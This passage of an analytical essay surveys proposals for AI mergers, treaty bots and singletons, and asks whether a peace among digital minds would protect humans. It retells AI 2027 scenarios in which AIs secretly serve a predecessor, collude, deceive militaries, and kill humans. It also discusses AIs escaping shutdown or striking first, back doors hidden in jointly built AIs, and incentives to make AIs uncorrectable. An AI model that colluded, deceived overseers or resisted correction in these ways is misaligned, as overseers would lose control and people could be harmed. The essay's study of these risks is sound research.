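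Dai had noticed a related problem in 2008. A note at the end of the first post defined the successor's goal using a weighted average of the parties' beliefs as well as their utility functions. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai reported that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. The cake example shows how. A robot that averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs would consider red and green equally likely, see no reason for the colour to affect who gets the cake, and split it. Alice and Bob would both prefer a robot that favours one or the other depending on the colour, even though this looks odd from outside.

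The same rule could be dangerous for humans. Suppose humans and an AI start with equal weights in a joint successor. Ten events follow, and all ten occur. The humans gave each a probability of 50%, and the AI gave each 90%. Each event multiplies the ratio of the human weight to the AI's by 0.5/0.9, so after ten events the ratio is

(0.5/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0028.

The human weight has fallen from one half to about 0.3%. Had only nine of the ten events occurred, it would be about 2.5%.

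The value of a 0.3% weight depends on the utility functions. If each side values resources logarithmically, so that doubling its share is always worth the same, the successor gives each side a share equal to its weight. Humans would get 0.3% of everything, which could be a comfortable living in a very large economy. But if each side values every extra unit of resources equally, the successor gives everything to the side with the larger weight, and humans get nothing. Humans would therefore want their utility function to reflect how much worse losing the last of their resources is than losing the first.

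The humans could also avoid the bet by adopting the AI's forecasts before the deal. Both sides would then give every observation the same probability, and the weights would never change. Harsanyi's formula with fixed weights is the special case of Critch's theorem in which the parties share their beliefs. Critch's theorem assumes that each party already knows the other's beliefs and has chosen to keep its own, so the humans in the example must have heard the AI's 90% and stuck to 50%.

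The difficulty is knowing whose forecasts are better. If the AI had a long public record of accurate predictions, this would be fairly easy, at least for the kinds of event in the record. But if humans adopt an AI's forecasts, the successor will also use those forecasts to judge what is good for humans, so a false forecast could harm humans even though their weight stays at one half. The AI might also want something in return for sharing its forecasts. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for information the other holds. Humans could instead insist on fixed weights and continue to disagree with the AI's forecasts, but both sides would then miss some bets they would have liked.

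### Who sets the weights

The theory does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a successor that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, because any change would be worse for that party.

*Values handshakes* suggests weighting each side's values by its chance of winning a war. If two superintelligent AIs agree that one has a 60% chance of winning, they could instead merge into a single AI that weights their values 60 to 40. Like a lottery over disputed territory, this would spare both sides the damage of a war.

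Merging agents by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities is hard to implement. Multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by ten leaves the party's preferences unchanged but gives it ten times the influence in the sum, so the parties have to agree on a scale before the weights mean anything. If both sides value every unit of resources equally, a successor with weights of 60% and 40% gives everything to the stronger side, and the weaker side would do better to fight for a 40% chance of winning. With equal weights, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, and the parties still have to choose one. Critch lists as an open problem how bargainers should select a plan when the weights allow several and only some leave both parties better off than having no deal.

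Parties also have reasons to lie. Critch notes that Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without a deal so that Bob offers her more weight. The commitment races that DiGiovanni describes could occur over weights as easily as over territory. A successful merger would end the need for further bargaining between the parties, but everything they will ever have would depend on a single negotiation.

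Under the rule in *Values handshakes*, the weight humans receive would depend on when they bargain. Humans who could still shut down data centres would have something to bargain with. If they waited until they had no chance of winning a conflict, their weight would be zero.

### Building the successor

An account of how the handover might work appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Combined with Dai's proposal, it gives roughly these steps:

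1. The parties agree on what the successor will want.
2. They design it together, along with the hardware it will run on, and each checks the design.
3. Each party replaces its own AI with the successor in stages, while the other monitors the replacement.
4. The original AIs cease to operate, and the successor controls everything.

The staged replacement is meant to discourage cheating. Suppose two equal sides each start with 100 units of computing infrastructure, and both have handed 30 to the successor. A side that breaks the deal at this point has 70 units against 130, made up of the 30 it gave away and the 100 the other side started with. When the handover is 80% complete, it has 20 against 180.

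This works only if the sides move together. If one side has handed over 30 units and the other nothing, the second can defect with its full 100 units against its opponents' 100. The temptation to defect is also greatest at the beginning, when neither side has given up much. Hidden data centres could also make defection viable. At the 30% stage, a defector would need a secret reserve of 60 units to match its opponents, and at the 80% stage it would need 160. *AI 2027* adds that once the successor runs most of a country's infrastructure, it will search that country for hidden data centres, so keeping a reserve secret becomes harder over time.

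The parties could instead build a treaty bot, which Guive's *The case for AI property rights* defines as an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Unlike agents that merge, the parties continue to exist, with their own goals and most of their resources. They have to agree on rules, but they don't have to combine their utility functions. However, they may keep looking for loopholes, so the bot must stay strong enough to police them for as long as the treaty lasts.

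Merged parties no longer compete, so none of them can gain an advantage by dropping a norm that protects humans. But the successor's goals have to include the norm, because if they leave it out, no rival remains that might restore it. Parties that use a treaty bot still compete within the treaty's rules, and that competition can erode any such norm the treaty does not cover.

A more modest version keeps enforcement inside each party's own systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. This requires no new sovereign AI, but each state must convince the others that its agents will refuse instructions that breach the treaty.

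### A merger over human heads

In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a deal that humans believe is their own produces a joint successor to two AIs. The leading American AI, Agent-5, secretly serves its predecessor, Agent-4, and doesn't care about humans. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, has different goals but is equally indifferent to humans. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans.

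Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. An arms race follows, and the AIs gain control of factories and armies. In 2029 they propose to end the race by having both countries replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which would want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as America replaces its chips.

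The deal is a real compromise, but only between the AIs. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and has no rival. For a while people live very well, with cures for most diseases and a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way of its expansion and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

In the story, every step of the merger works as the theory requires. Each AI gets a successor that it can trust, and neither has to fight. The humans can see and monitor the replacement of the hardware, but they rely on the AIs to tell them the new system's goals. They think they are parties to the agreement, but they have no weight in Harsanyi's formula. The story shows that humans could watch a merger closely and still not learn whose goals it combined, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

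Humans fare better in a later scenario made with the same team, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), partly because an AI that shares their goals takes part in the negotiations. Here Consensus-1 is a treaty bot. Two AIs with alien goals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of many countries' weapons. They offer a deal to Elara-3, which serves the United States. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would get 25% on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 could also do as it likes with Earth.

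Elara-3's side would probably win a war, so this share is small for its strength. But Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths and cannot bear the risk of losing everything, and the other two take advantage of that. If bargaining determines the weights in a merger, a party might get less weight because it cares about human lives.

Enforcing the deal in this scenario requires new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, inspectors shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but hardly anyone else learns of it. Even the AIs aren't sure that they have built the deal into Consensus-1 correctly. The deal holds, and humans survive and settle other galaxies, but three quarters of space is permanently closed to them. China's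 leaders find out too late that the AI they relied on has bargained away their future.

### Whether real AI systems could merge

Present AI systems are neural networks, with no explicit utility function to put into a weighted sum. Guive argues that such networks are opaque even to themselves, more like brains than like formally verifiable software. If a system's preferences are inconsistent or change with the wording of a question, Harsanyi's first assumption fails, and it isn't clear what the system's share of the successor's goals would be. Dai acknowledged in 2008 that some goals, such as answering philosophical questions, might not fit the model of utility maximisation, but suggested that an intelligence could satisfy those first and then maximise a utility function for the rest.

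AI systems might be able to merge without a formula, by negotiating a written description of the compromise and training a successor to follow it. *AI 2027* takes this view, reasoning that anyone who can reliably make a superintelligence follow a specification could also make it follow a treaty. But developers cannot yet do this reliably even for one party's wishes, and *AI 2027* calls co-designing such a successor impossible today. In the story, an AI called Agent-4 has a similar problem. It finds conflicting drives when it looks for its own goals, so it designs Agent-5 simply to keep the world safe for Agent-4. Two parties could likewise build a successor to protect them both, but they would still have to decide what it should do when protecting one harms the other.

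Joint construction also gives each party a chance to cheat. Guive warns that a party might hide a back door in a treaty bot while helping to build it, and the same could happen with a joint successor. Some back doors may be impossible to detect. A less sophisticated party might also be unable to design or inspect the new AI, and humans would be in that position when dealing with superhuman AIs. Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to verify than an old one may therefore be true for two equally capable AIs but of little use to humans.

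Another objection is that an AI that humans can correct seemingly could not merge with one that they can't. Dai considers this case in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post. The correctable AI allows a human to shut it down or change how it works, and makes sure that its successors do too. If humans could correct the joint successor, they could rewrite it to ignore the other AI's goals, so the other AI would refuse to merge. If they couldn't, the correctable AI would have built a successor outside human control, which its design forbids.

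If merging brings large gains, correctable AIs would miss out on them and fall behind. Accepting correction would then be another norm that protects humans but tends to erode under competition, and a developer that wanted its AI to stay competitive would have a reason to make it uncorrectable. Dai also concludes that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and so would have no reason to preserve the laws that protect humans.

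The conflict is less severe if humans take part in the deal. They could authorise a successor they cannot correct, in return for a guaranteed weight in its goals, but they would have to be very sure of the design before giving up the power to fix it. Their AI could instead stay correctable and join a treaty, as Elara-3 does. The other parties would need assurance that correcting the AI would not release it from the treaty, so the treaty bot would have to hold the humans to the treaty as well.

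## A single world authority formed by agreement among digital minds

A treaty bot that could enforce its terms on every power in the world would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if an independent space colony were within reach.

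In *Singleton and programming*, an early message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds and have almost any goal, including letting people pursue their own goals without coercion. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all count. Even a moral code could be a singleton if everyone followed it and it required them to favour others who did. Digital minds would come close to this if each ran a program that cooperated only with programs that keep a norm.

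A singleton could also do very little. Bostrom describes a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security. Those living under it would hardly notice it from day to day.

### Why a treaty might not stop erosion

In the paper on human evolution, Bostrom argued that only a singleton (a single world authority) could keep selection from removing traits that slow growth. In the earlier calculation, norm-keepers grew at 9% per period and norm-droppers at 10%. A government that rules both could tax the droppers and pay the proceeds to the keepers to equalize their growth. If each group holds half the wealth, a tax of 0.5% of the droppers' wealth per period makes both grow at 9.5%.

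But the whole country now grows more slowly than a neighbour that ignores the norm. If the neighbour grows at 10% and starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it will hold half of it after about 1,009 periods. Selection therefore continues among countries even though the government has stopped it among its citizens. A singleton has no neighbour to outgrow it, so it can keep the tax indefinitely.

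An ordinary treaty could impose the same tax everywhere, but it would fail if one power stayed out, left or cheated. A treaty that nobody could refuse, leave or break would already be a singleton, which Bostrom calls a stable alliance of leading powers. The singleton would also have to control what happens inside its borders, because new kinds of agent could overturn it from within. Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for different kinds of mind, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous ones.

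### Forming one by agreement

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human organisation has grown over time from bands to nation states and international bodies. One power might outgrow or conquer the others. The essay *freeing thucydides* considers another route, in which rivals use AI to negotiate and enforce a settlement.

Rivals often fight even though some settlement would leave both better off. The essay takes two explanations from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell: states hide how strong they are, and they cannot bind themselves to keep a settlement after the balance of power changes. A declining state may therefore attack a rising one while it still can. An enforcer that both sides trusted would remove that reason to attack.

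The members would have to include every power that could wreck the arrangement, and they would have to join before any of them could win alone. In a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, that chance could be lost because the first AI able to disable its rivals attacks as soon as it can. It succeeds if it can prepare the attack before its rival catches up and prepares a defence. If the rival is about 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the leader almost certainly ends up alone. If the rival is 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the leader's chance of success falls to about 0.3%.

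If neither side can be sure of winning, both may have a lot to gain from a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example set shortly before AI becomes far more capable than humans. The United States and China each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser keeps 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed

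√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

Each side would much rather have a guaranteed 5,000 units. More generally, if a side wins with probability p, it values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10,000^p units, so it prefers an even split as long as p is below about 0.92.

A shift in power can undo this deal. Suppose the two sides agree to an even split, and one side's chance of winning then rises to 95%. Breaking the deal is now worth about 6,310 units to that side, more than the 5,000 it gets from the split. The weaker side would accept anything above 1.6 units, so the two could renegotiate, but the stronger side could demand nearly everything. Digital minds that value every unit equally have even less reason to agree. The original gamble was worth 5,000.5 units to them, slightly more than the split, so they would prefer the split only to avoid the damage of a war.

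Some parties might not bargain at all. *freeing thucydides* mentions countries that have already made themselves unable to make deals, and agents that value their opponents' losses as an end in itself. Human leaders might also distrust the AIs. The essay predicts that this distrust will matter less once AIs run armies and economies, because leaders will then hear the case for the deal from systems they already rely on. But those systems may have helped to write the deal, so their advice would be poor evidence that the deal protects humans.

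A shift in power could undo the deal, so the parties would have to give up the means of breaking it while they still want it. The essay predicts that they would pool hard power, such as weapons and other tools of coercion, and perhaps leave out matters such as culture. The American states did something similar when they gave hard power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never created a global body with enough force to bind them all.

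A world authority that controlled every weapon but not the settlement of space might lose its supremacy without a fight. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly grow far larger than societies without it, and could then easily coerce them.

Whoever disarms first is exposed, so the parties would probably pool their power in stages, as in the handover to a joint successor. Forethought suggests that until then they could increase their power at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach gives a decisive advantage, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union helped meet the second condition by limiting missile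 defences, which kept each side vulnerable to the other. A sudden breakthrough in AI could end that kind of balance before the authority was ready.

Powers that refuse to join could enjoy the peace without following the norm. In the tax example, members grow at 9.5% and a holdout at 10%, so excluding the holdout from trade would make joining worthwhile only if it reduced the holdout's growth by more than half a percentage point. Exclusion does little harm while the membership is small, but more as others join. A large power could therefore delay joining until the founders offered it better terms. The founders might use force instead, but Bostrom warns that this would be dangerous if their opponents were strong.

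The authority would also have to check that members comply. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes joint inspection teams of emulated brains, to which every member would contribute copies of its own loyal minds. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members could watch what the inspectors see. Any single inspector could raise the alarm. To keep inspectors from passing on military secrets, the members would allow only short, public messages and regularly return each inspector to an earlier saved state, which erases its memory of the inspection.

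Inspectors would have to look inside private computers, where digital minds could live and multiply unseen. Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography could make some things easier to hide there. *freeing thucydides* concedes that every means of verification must itself be verified, but argues that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. This is plausible when the alternative is a ruinous war, but less reassuring if one successful cheat could take over the world. A body that only verified promises would need much less power, but its members would have to punish violations themselves.

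Finally, the members must bind the authority. Once it can defeat all of them combined, they can't punish it, so its limits must be built into its design. Bostrom and Shulman suggest staffing institutions with exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a constitution, but note that this method could enforce tyranny as well as minority rights. They also want several groups in society to jointly supervise any autonomous military force, which would make a coup harder but might cause deadlock.

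Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) expresses doubt that anyone can unify power and thought in a single stable agency. This objection is weaker against an authority that only enforces a narrow set of rules than against a mind that plans everything. But even the narrower authority would have to interpret its rules consistently in circumstances its founders never imagined.

### Superorganisms and Hanson's reply

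Shulman also argues that selection might make digital minds much better at acting together than people are. A superorganism, in this sense, is a group of related emulated brains whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its main advantage is that it can copy and delete its members without their objecting:

1. The group saves a worker at its most alert, makes a copy for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour.
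2. It trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeps the best and deletes the rest. Repeating this produces better and better workers.
3. It tests copies for loyalty and replaces them before their values drift, so members can trust one another without courts.
4. Once wages barely cover the cost of running a mind, even a modest advantage lets the group outbid others for the hardware they need to survive.

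Some people might accept deletion on these terms. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Others might be willing to die for a cause if their copies carried it on.

A country could ban superorganisms, but it might fall behind countries that allowed them. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost members once it had captured or built enough hardware.

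Shulman concludes that superorganisms would dominate an unregulated market, and that joint inspection teams could then bind many of them into a singleton, or single world authority. A government could assign a loyal copy of a digital mind to watch each resident. Such surveillance could protect a liberal constitution or keep a totalitarian state in power permanently.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that organisms and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty at small scales but much less at large ones. Members of a firm, for example, share values more closely than members of a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and correcting every divergence could take substantial resources. Shared values also don't guarantee coordinated action.

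Using one standard mind for everything has disadvantages, because the best all-round mind may be much worse at each task than a specialist, and copies that specialise in different tasks may be impossible to merge again. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. For example, an emulated worker could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Hanson argues that Shulman has shown at most that organisations would become somewhat larger, and that there would still be many of them.

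Hanson's reply is persuasive against the idea that shared values could let one group grow to cover the world. It is less persuasive against Shulman's inspection teams, which allow groups with different values to enforce an agreement. Hanson's alternative also depends on someone enforcing property rights between groups. If many groups remain with no authority over them, competition can still erode the norms that protect humans.

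Superorganisms might also make a world authority harder to build. Bostrom and Shulman note that better coordination within small groups can weaken coordination at higher levels, as when companies form a cartel to resist regulation. Threatening individual members of a superorganism would achieve little, so an authority would have to punish the group by obstructing its goals or penalising whoever created it.

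### Treaties that AI agents enforce on themselves

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states' own AI agents refuse to breach a treaty, so no ruler is needed. Before acting, an agent looks for treaty provisions that its goal or plan might violate and considers plausible interpretations of them. If the text is unclear, it can consult other law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It then estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

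Digital minds that would not break a treaty could reduce the need for inspections that reveal military secrets. They could also make some promises survive a shift in power. For example, a leading state might promise to share the benefits of AI with weaker states. The weaker states would normally expect the sharing to stop once they could no longer threaten the leader. The promise would be more credible if the leader's policy were carried out by digital minds that would not break the treaty.

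AI systems can already do some of the legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but found their substantive analysis weak. The proposal also reports experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which AI models correctly described how to identify customary international law but didn't use that method to reach their answers. An agent might also favour interpretations that please its own government. Greater legal skill would not necessarily prevent this, since it could make the agent's arguments for those interpretations more convincing.

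A state whose agents pass inspection could later replace them or move forbidden work to a department that uses different agents. The proposal also does not address private actors, so independent digital minds could abandon a norm that every state's agents followed. Treaty-following agents could help states keep an agreement they still want, but could not stop competition from actors outside it.

### Stability and the risk of permanence

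The case for a very stable order rests partly on how fast digital societies could change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but ran on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. They conclude that "human security therefore requires the establishment of ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". They offer this very tentatively, as one of many propositions they aren't ready to endorse with confidence, and the proposition doesn't specify that the peace must come from a singleton.

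Suppose an upheaval happens every 50 years at human speed, and digital society runs 1,000 times faster. An 80-year life then includes 1,600 upheavals, one every 18 days. If each has a 1% chance of killing a given person, the chance of surviving them all is

0.99^1,600 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

For the person to have a 90% chance of surviving, the risk from each upheaval would have to be below about 1 in 15,000. But if society runs only ten times faster, there are 16 upheavals, and a 1% risk from each leaves about an 85% chance of surviving them all. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of politics and war speeds up. Negotiations between digital minds might run a thousand times faster, but factories and armies probably would not.

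A singleton could provide this stability, but it could make a bad order just as stable. Bostrom lists ways a world of many states limits the damage from one bad government. Other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and successful societies elsewhere may inspire reform. None of these checks would work against a singleton, which might also use surveillance and mind control to prevent internal challenges. *freeing thucydides* describes how an agreement could produce a bad order that lasts. If the AIs are loyal to political leaders and not to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everyone else's property and make the new distribution permanent.

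Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several powerful AIs would probably be safer for humans than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI dominated, there would be a 10% chance that it was an ally of humans. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be allies, and humans might also find a place in coalitions with others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent war between AIs could reverse this conclusion, because humans might die as bystanders.

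The example assumes that each AI's values are largely independent of the others'. If developers train the AIs in similar ways, nearly all of them might share human values, or nearly none. A singleton formed by agreement also differs from one AI that defeats the rest, because the tenth of AIs that are friendly to humans could demand protection for humans as a condition of joining. The other AIs would have reason to accept this demand only if the friendly ones had enough power to make the agreement fail.

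### Safeguards in the founding agreement

The most obvious safeguard is to limit the authority's powers, though this leaves people less protected from everyone else. An authority that can only prevent war has fewer legal ways to oppress people than one that runs the economy. But, as with a treaty bot, competition could still erode any norm that the authority's rules don't cover. To prevent this, the authority would need to enforce people's property rights and other protections, and perhaps to tax or restrict those who gain by ignoring them. It would also need extensive powers of inspection, which a bad authority could abuse.

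If later generations could amend the agreement, they could correct its mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that remove the will to reverse them. They suggest that saved earlier versions of a digital mind could examine proposed changes to it and veto them, which might keep an enforcer's values from drifting. But votes on amendments would need the same protection against mass copying as any election. An expiry date, which Forethought suggests for resource-sharing deals, would also be risky for humans, who would have to renegotiate when they might have much less to bargain with.

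A right to leave protects people from a bad government only if they have somewhere else to go. If the authority let groups become fully independent, those groups could drop its norms, outgrow it and restart the competition it was meant to stop. A safer version would let people move between societies that share the same basic rules. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a diversity of societies. Moving between them would help someone escape a badly run society, but not a bad central authority.

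A human veto would let humans block changes even if digital minds vastly outnumbered them. But it would not remove harmful rules already in the founding agreement, and the authority would have to respect the veto without the threat of punishment. Persuasive AIs might also talk humans into giving up their protections. To prevent this, Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting human exposure to extreme AI persuasion and using guardian AIs to help people deal with persuasive systems.

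The speed of digital society would limit what a human veto could cover. If digital society runs 1,000 times faster than human society, a week of human deliberation would last about 19 years for digital minds. They would have a strong reason to avoid any system in which humans approved routine decisions. They might accept a veto limited to changes in human property, safety and political rights, since most of their own affairs could continue while humans decided.

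## Arguments over whether a peace among digital minds would include humans

Safeguards for humans are useful only if the digital minds that make an agreement have a reason to include them. Writers have disagreed since at least 2009 about whether digital minds would. Most of the argument is about whether AIs would let humans keep their property once AIs can do all the work.

### One law for everyone

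In his 2009 post *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared living alongside advanced robots or AIs to moving to another country. Emigrants want a place where they can earn a living and where nobody will rob or kill them, not one whose people are weak and stupid or share their answers to a survey of values. So while humans still have skills to sell, they should want AIs that are capable and obey the law. Once AIs are vastly more capable, humans will be more like people choosing where to retire. They will have little to sell and will mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought that in a very rich economy the income from that property would buy humans a comfortable place, though not a central one.

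This depends on AIs keeping the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, a condition Hanson stated openly. If they do, an AI that broke the law to rob humans would weaken its own protection.

One reader objected that if engineers could make AIs value obedience to the law, they could give them other good values too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson considered a similar proposal from the philosopher David Chalmers, who hoped for AIs that provably keep certain benign values and pass them on to every system they create. Hanson thought that even attempting such a proof would require very strict controls, and that it would be easier for each generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties under an enforced contract. But humans would be the older generation in this contract, and they would eventually depend on AIs to enforce it against other AIs.

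*Liberalism Forever* (2026) shares some of Hanson's confidence in institutions. It argues that longtermists, who focus on improving the far future, sometimes give too little weight to tools from economics, political science and law, and that using these tools tends to make bad futures look less likely. It also says existing institutions may need radical changes to bring AIs into the economic and political order.

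### Law without humans

Dai replied to Hanson ten years later in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai thought merged AIs would need no laws among themselves, so trying to carry human institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile.

This reply is strong if merging leaves no separate AIs. If it leaves several blocs, they still need rules for dealing with one another. Guive Assadi, whose *The case for AI property rights* defined the treaty bot, doubts that merging has any use. But the technical example Assadi gives in episode 48 of Daniel Filan's podcast *AXRP* (2026) is averaging the weights of two neural networks, whereas Dai proposed a new agent that pursues an agreed combination of goals.

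In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument that doesn't depend on AIs merging. They think a single AI might well come to dominate, but they suppose for the sake of argument that many AIs remain and enforce property rights among themselves. They argue that two AIs could agree not to touch each other's things without a trade, without having to recognise human claims to most of the Earth if humans couldn't put up much of a fight.

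Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could steal from humans without getting a reputation among other AIs as a thief, just as nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen concludes that he will rob his neighbours. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore that of humans without contradiction. AIs also might not need reputations, because they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or oversee the construction of a third AI that they both trust. Humans couldn't join these deals because they lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design or to tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

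Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. One can easily predict that the humans would take over, but not when or how.

The hen example shows that respect for property can stop at a boundary, but not that the boundary would fall between AIs and humans. The strongest AIs might exclude weaker AIs as well. Unlike the mice, humans understand contracts, own things under a working legal system, and may have traded with AIs for years before AIs could do without humans.

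Assadi stresses this difference. People don't trade with ants because they can't explain an offer to them. If they could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes. Human organisations of very unequal sophistication do trade peacefully. Someone who sells ice cream on a beach may never understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't seize the ice cream. This is true, but both live under a government stronger than Amazon, so the example would be less reassuring if the most capable AIs also ran the police.

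Filan points out that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill pigs anyway. If fear of setting a bad precedent were a powerful motive, people who expect to live under far more capable AIs would have a reason to stop. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi replies that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about AIs judging human conduct, whereas every AI will know that better AIs are coming. Eating habits are weak evidence about AIs, but they suggest that an agent can understand this argument without changing its behavior.

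### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers the earlier period, when humans still have something to sell. It models AIs that are moderately powerful, can reason strategically, and have goals that partly conflict with human goals.

Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has a reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to escape. It can also foresee that governments would help the company recapture it, so it does better to disable its opponents before they can act. Humans can work this out too, and have the same reason to strike first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to destroy or permanently disempower the other, although both would be better off at peace.

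Salib and Goldstein reject two obvious solutions. Threatening to punish the AI adds little deterrence when it already expects to be shut down. Granting it a right not to be shut down isn't credible, because humans might withdraw the right later, and the right benefits the AI only by making humans worse off. A contract not to attack would also fail because, as Salib explains in episode 44 of AXRP, no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

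They propose instead that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Salib gives the example of humans trading an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. A court can enforce this contract because the court would still exist if one side broke it. The threat of a lawsuit also reduces the gain from cheating. In another of Salib's examples, someone who cheats on a sale gains 5 if there are no courts but only 2 if the victim can sue, which is less than they would gain from an honest deal.

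Humans and AIs both gain from each deal and can make another one the next day. A war happens only once and ends the trade. Trade is therefore worth more than victory if it continues for long enough, and the less humans have to offer, the longer it must continue. Suppose victory would be worth 1,000 units to an AI, after subtracting its losses from the war, and trade with humans is worth 10 units a year. Peace is better for the AI if it expects trade to last more than 100 years. If human work loses most of its value and trade is worth only 1 unit a year, the AI must expect trade to last more than 1,000 years.

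Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something to offer for longer than many people expect, because of comparative advantage. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs earns more by paying a human $20 an hour for bookkeeping than by doing it itself, even if the AI is better at bookkeeping. But this depends on the AI's time being scarce. If a second copy of the AI can keep the books on hardware that costs $1 an hour, a human who works at the same speed can charge no more than $1 an hour.

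A simple calculation gives the most that humans could get by bargaining. Its numbers are only illustrations, as are those in the later calculations. Suppose humans and AIs together produce 100 units. A division is stable if no group could do better by leaving and working on its own. The AIs must therefore get at least what they could produce without humans, and so

human share ≤ 100 − what the AIs produce without humans.

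Humans could get up to 60 if the AIs could produce 40 alone, but at most 2 if the AIs could produce 98 alone. Humans might get less in either case, because the calculation doesn't determine how the two sides split the gain from working together.

The result depends on who controls the land and machines. Suppose AIs and humans could produce 100 units together, while the AIs could produce 40 with their own equipment, or 98 if they also took everything humans own. If the law reliably prevents them from taking it, humans can ask for up to 60 units. If the AIs can take it easily, humans can ask for only 2, so secure property is worth 58 units to humans in this example. If humans could destroy 20 units' worth of output while resisting, the AIs would be left with 78, and humans could ask for up to 22. Assadi makes a similar point about insurgents, who often lose but can do the winner serious harm.

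The limit also assumes that the AIs can all leave together. If they don't trust one another enough to do that, some of them may need human partners, and humans can ask for more. Better commitments among AIs therefore weaken humans' bargaining position, even if human work stays just as useful.

Trade gives an AI no reason for peace if it can win a war with almost no losses and has no use for humans. Salib accepts that the prisoner's dilemma disappears when AIs are strong enough to have nothing to fear. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, likewise limits the analysis to AIs of roughly human power, because bargaining models don't apply when the gap in power is like that between people and ants. Goldstein thinks war is quite likely even between rough equals, because each side will find it hard to measure the other's strength and rapid growth in AI capabilities could soon make any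 bargain out of date.

### The fear of being next

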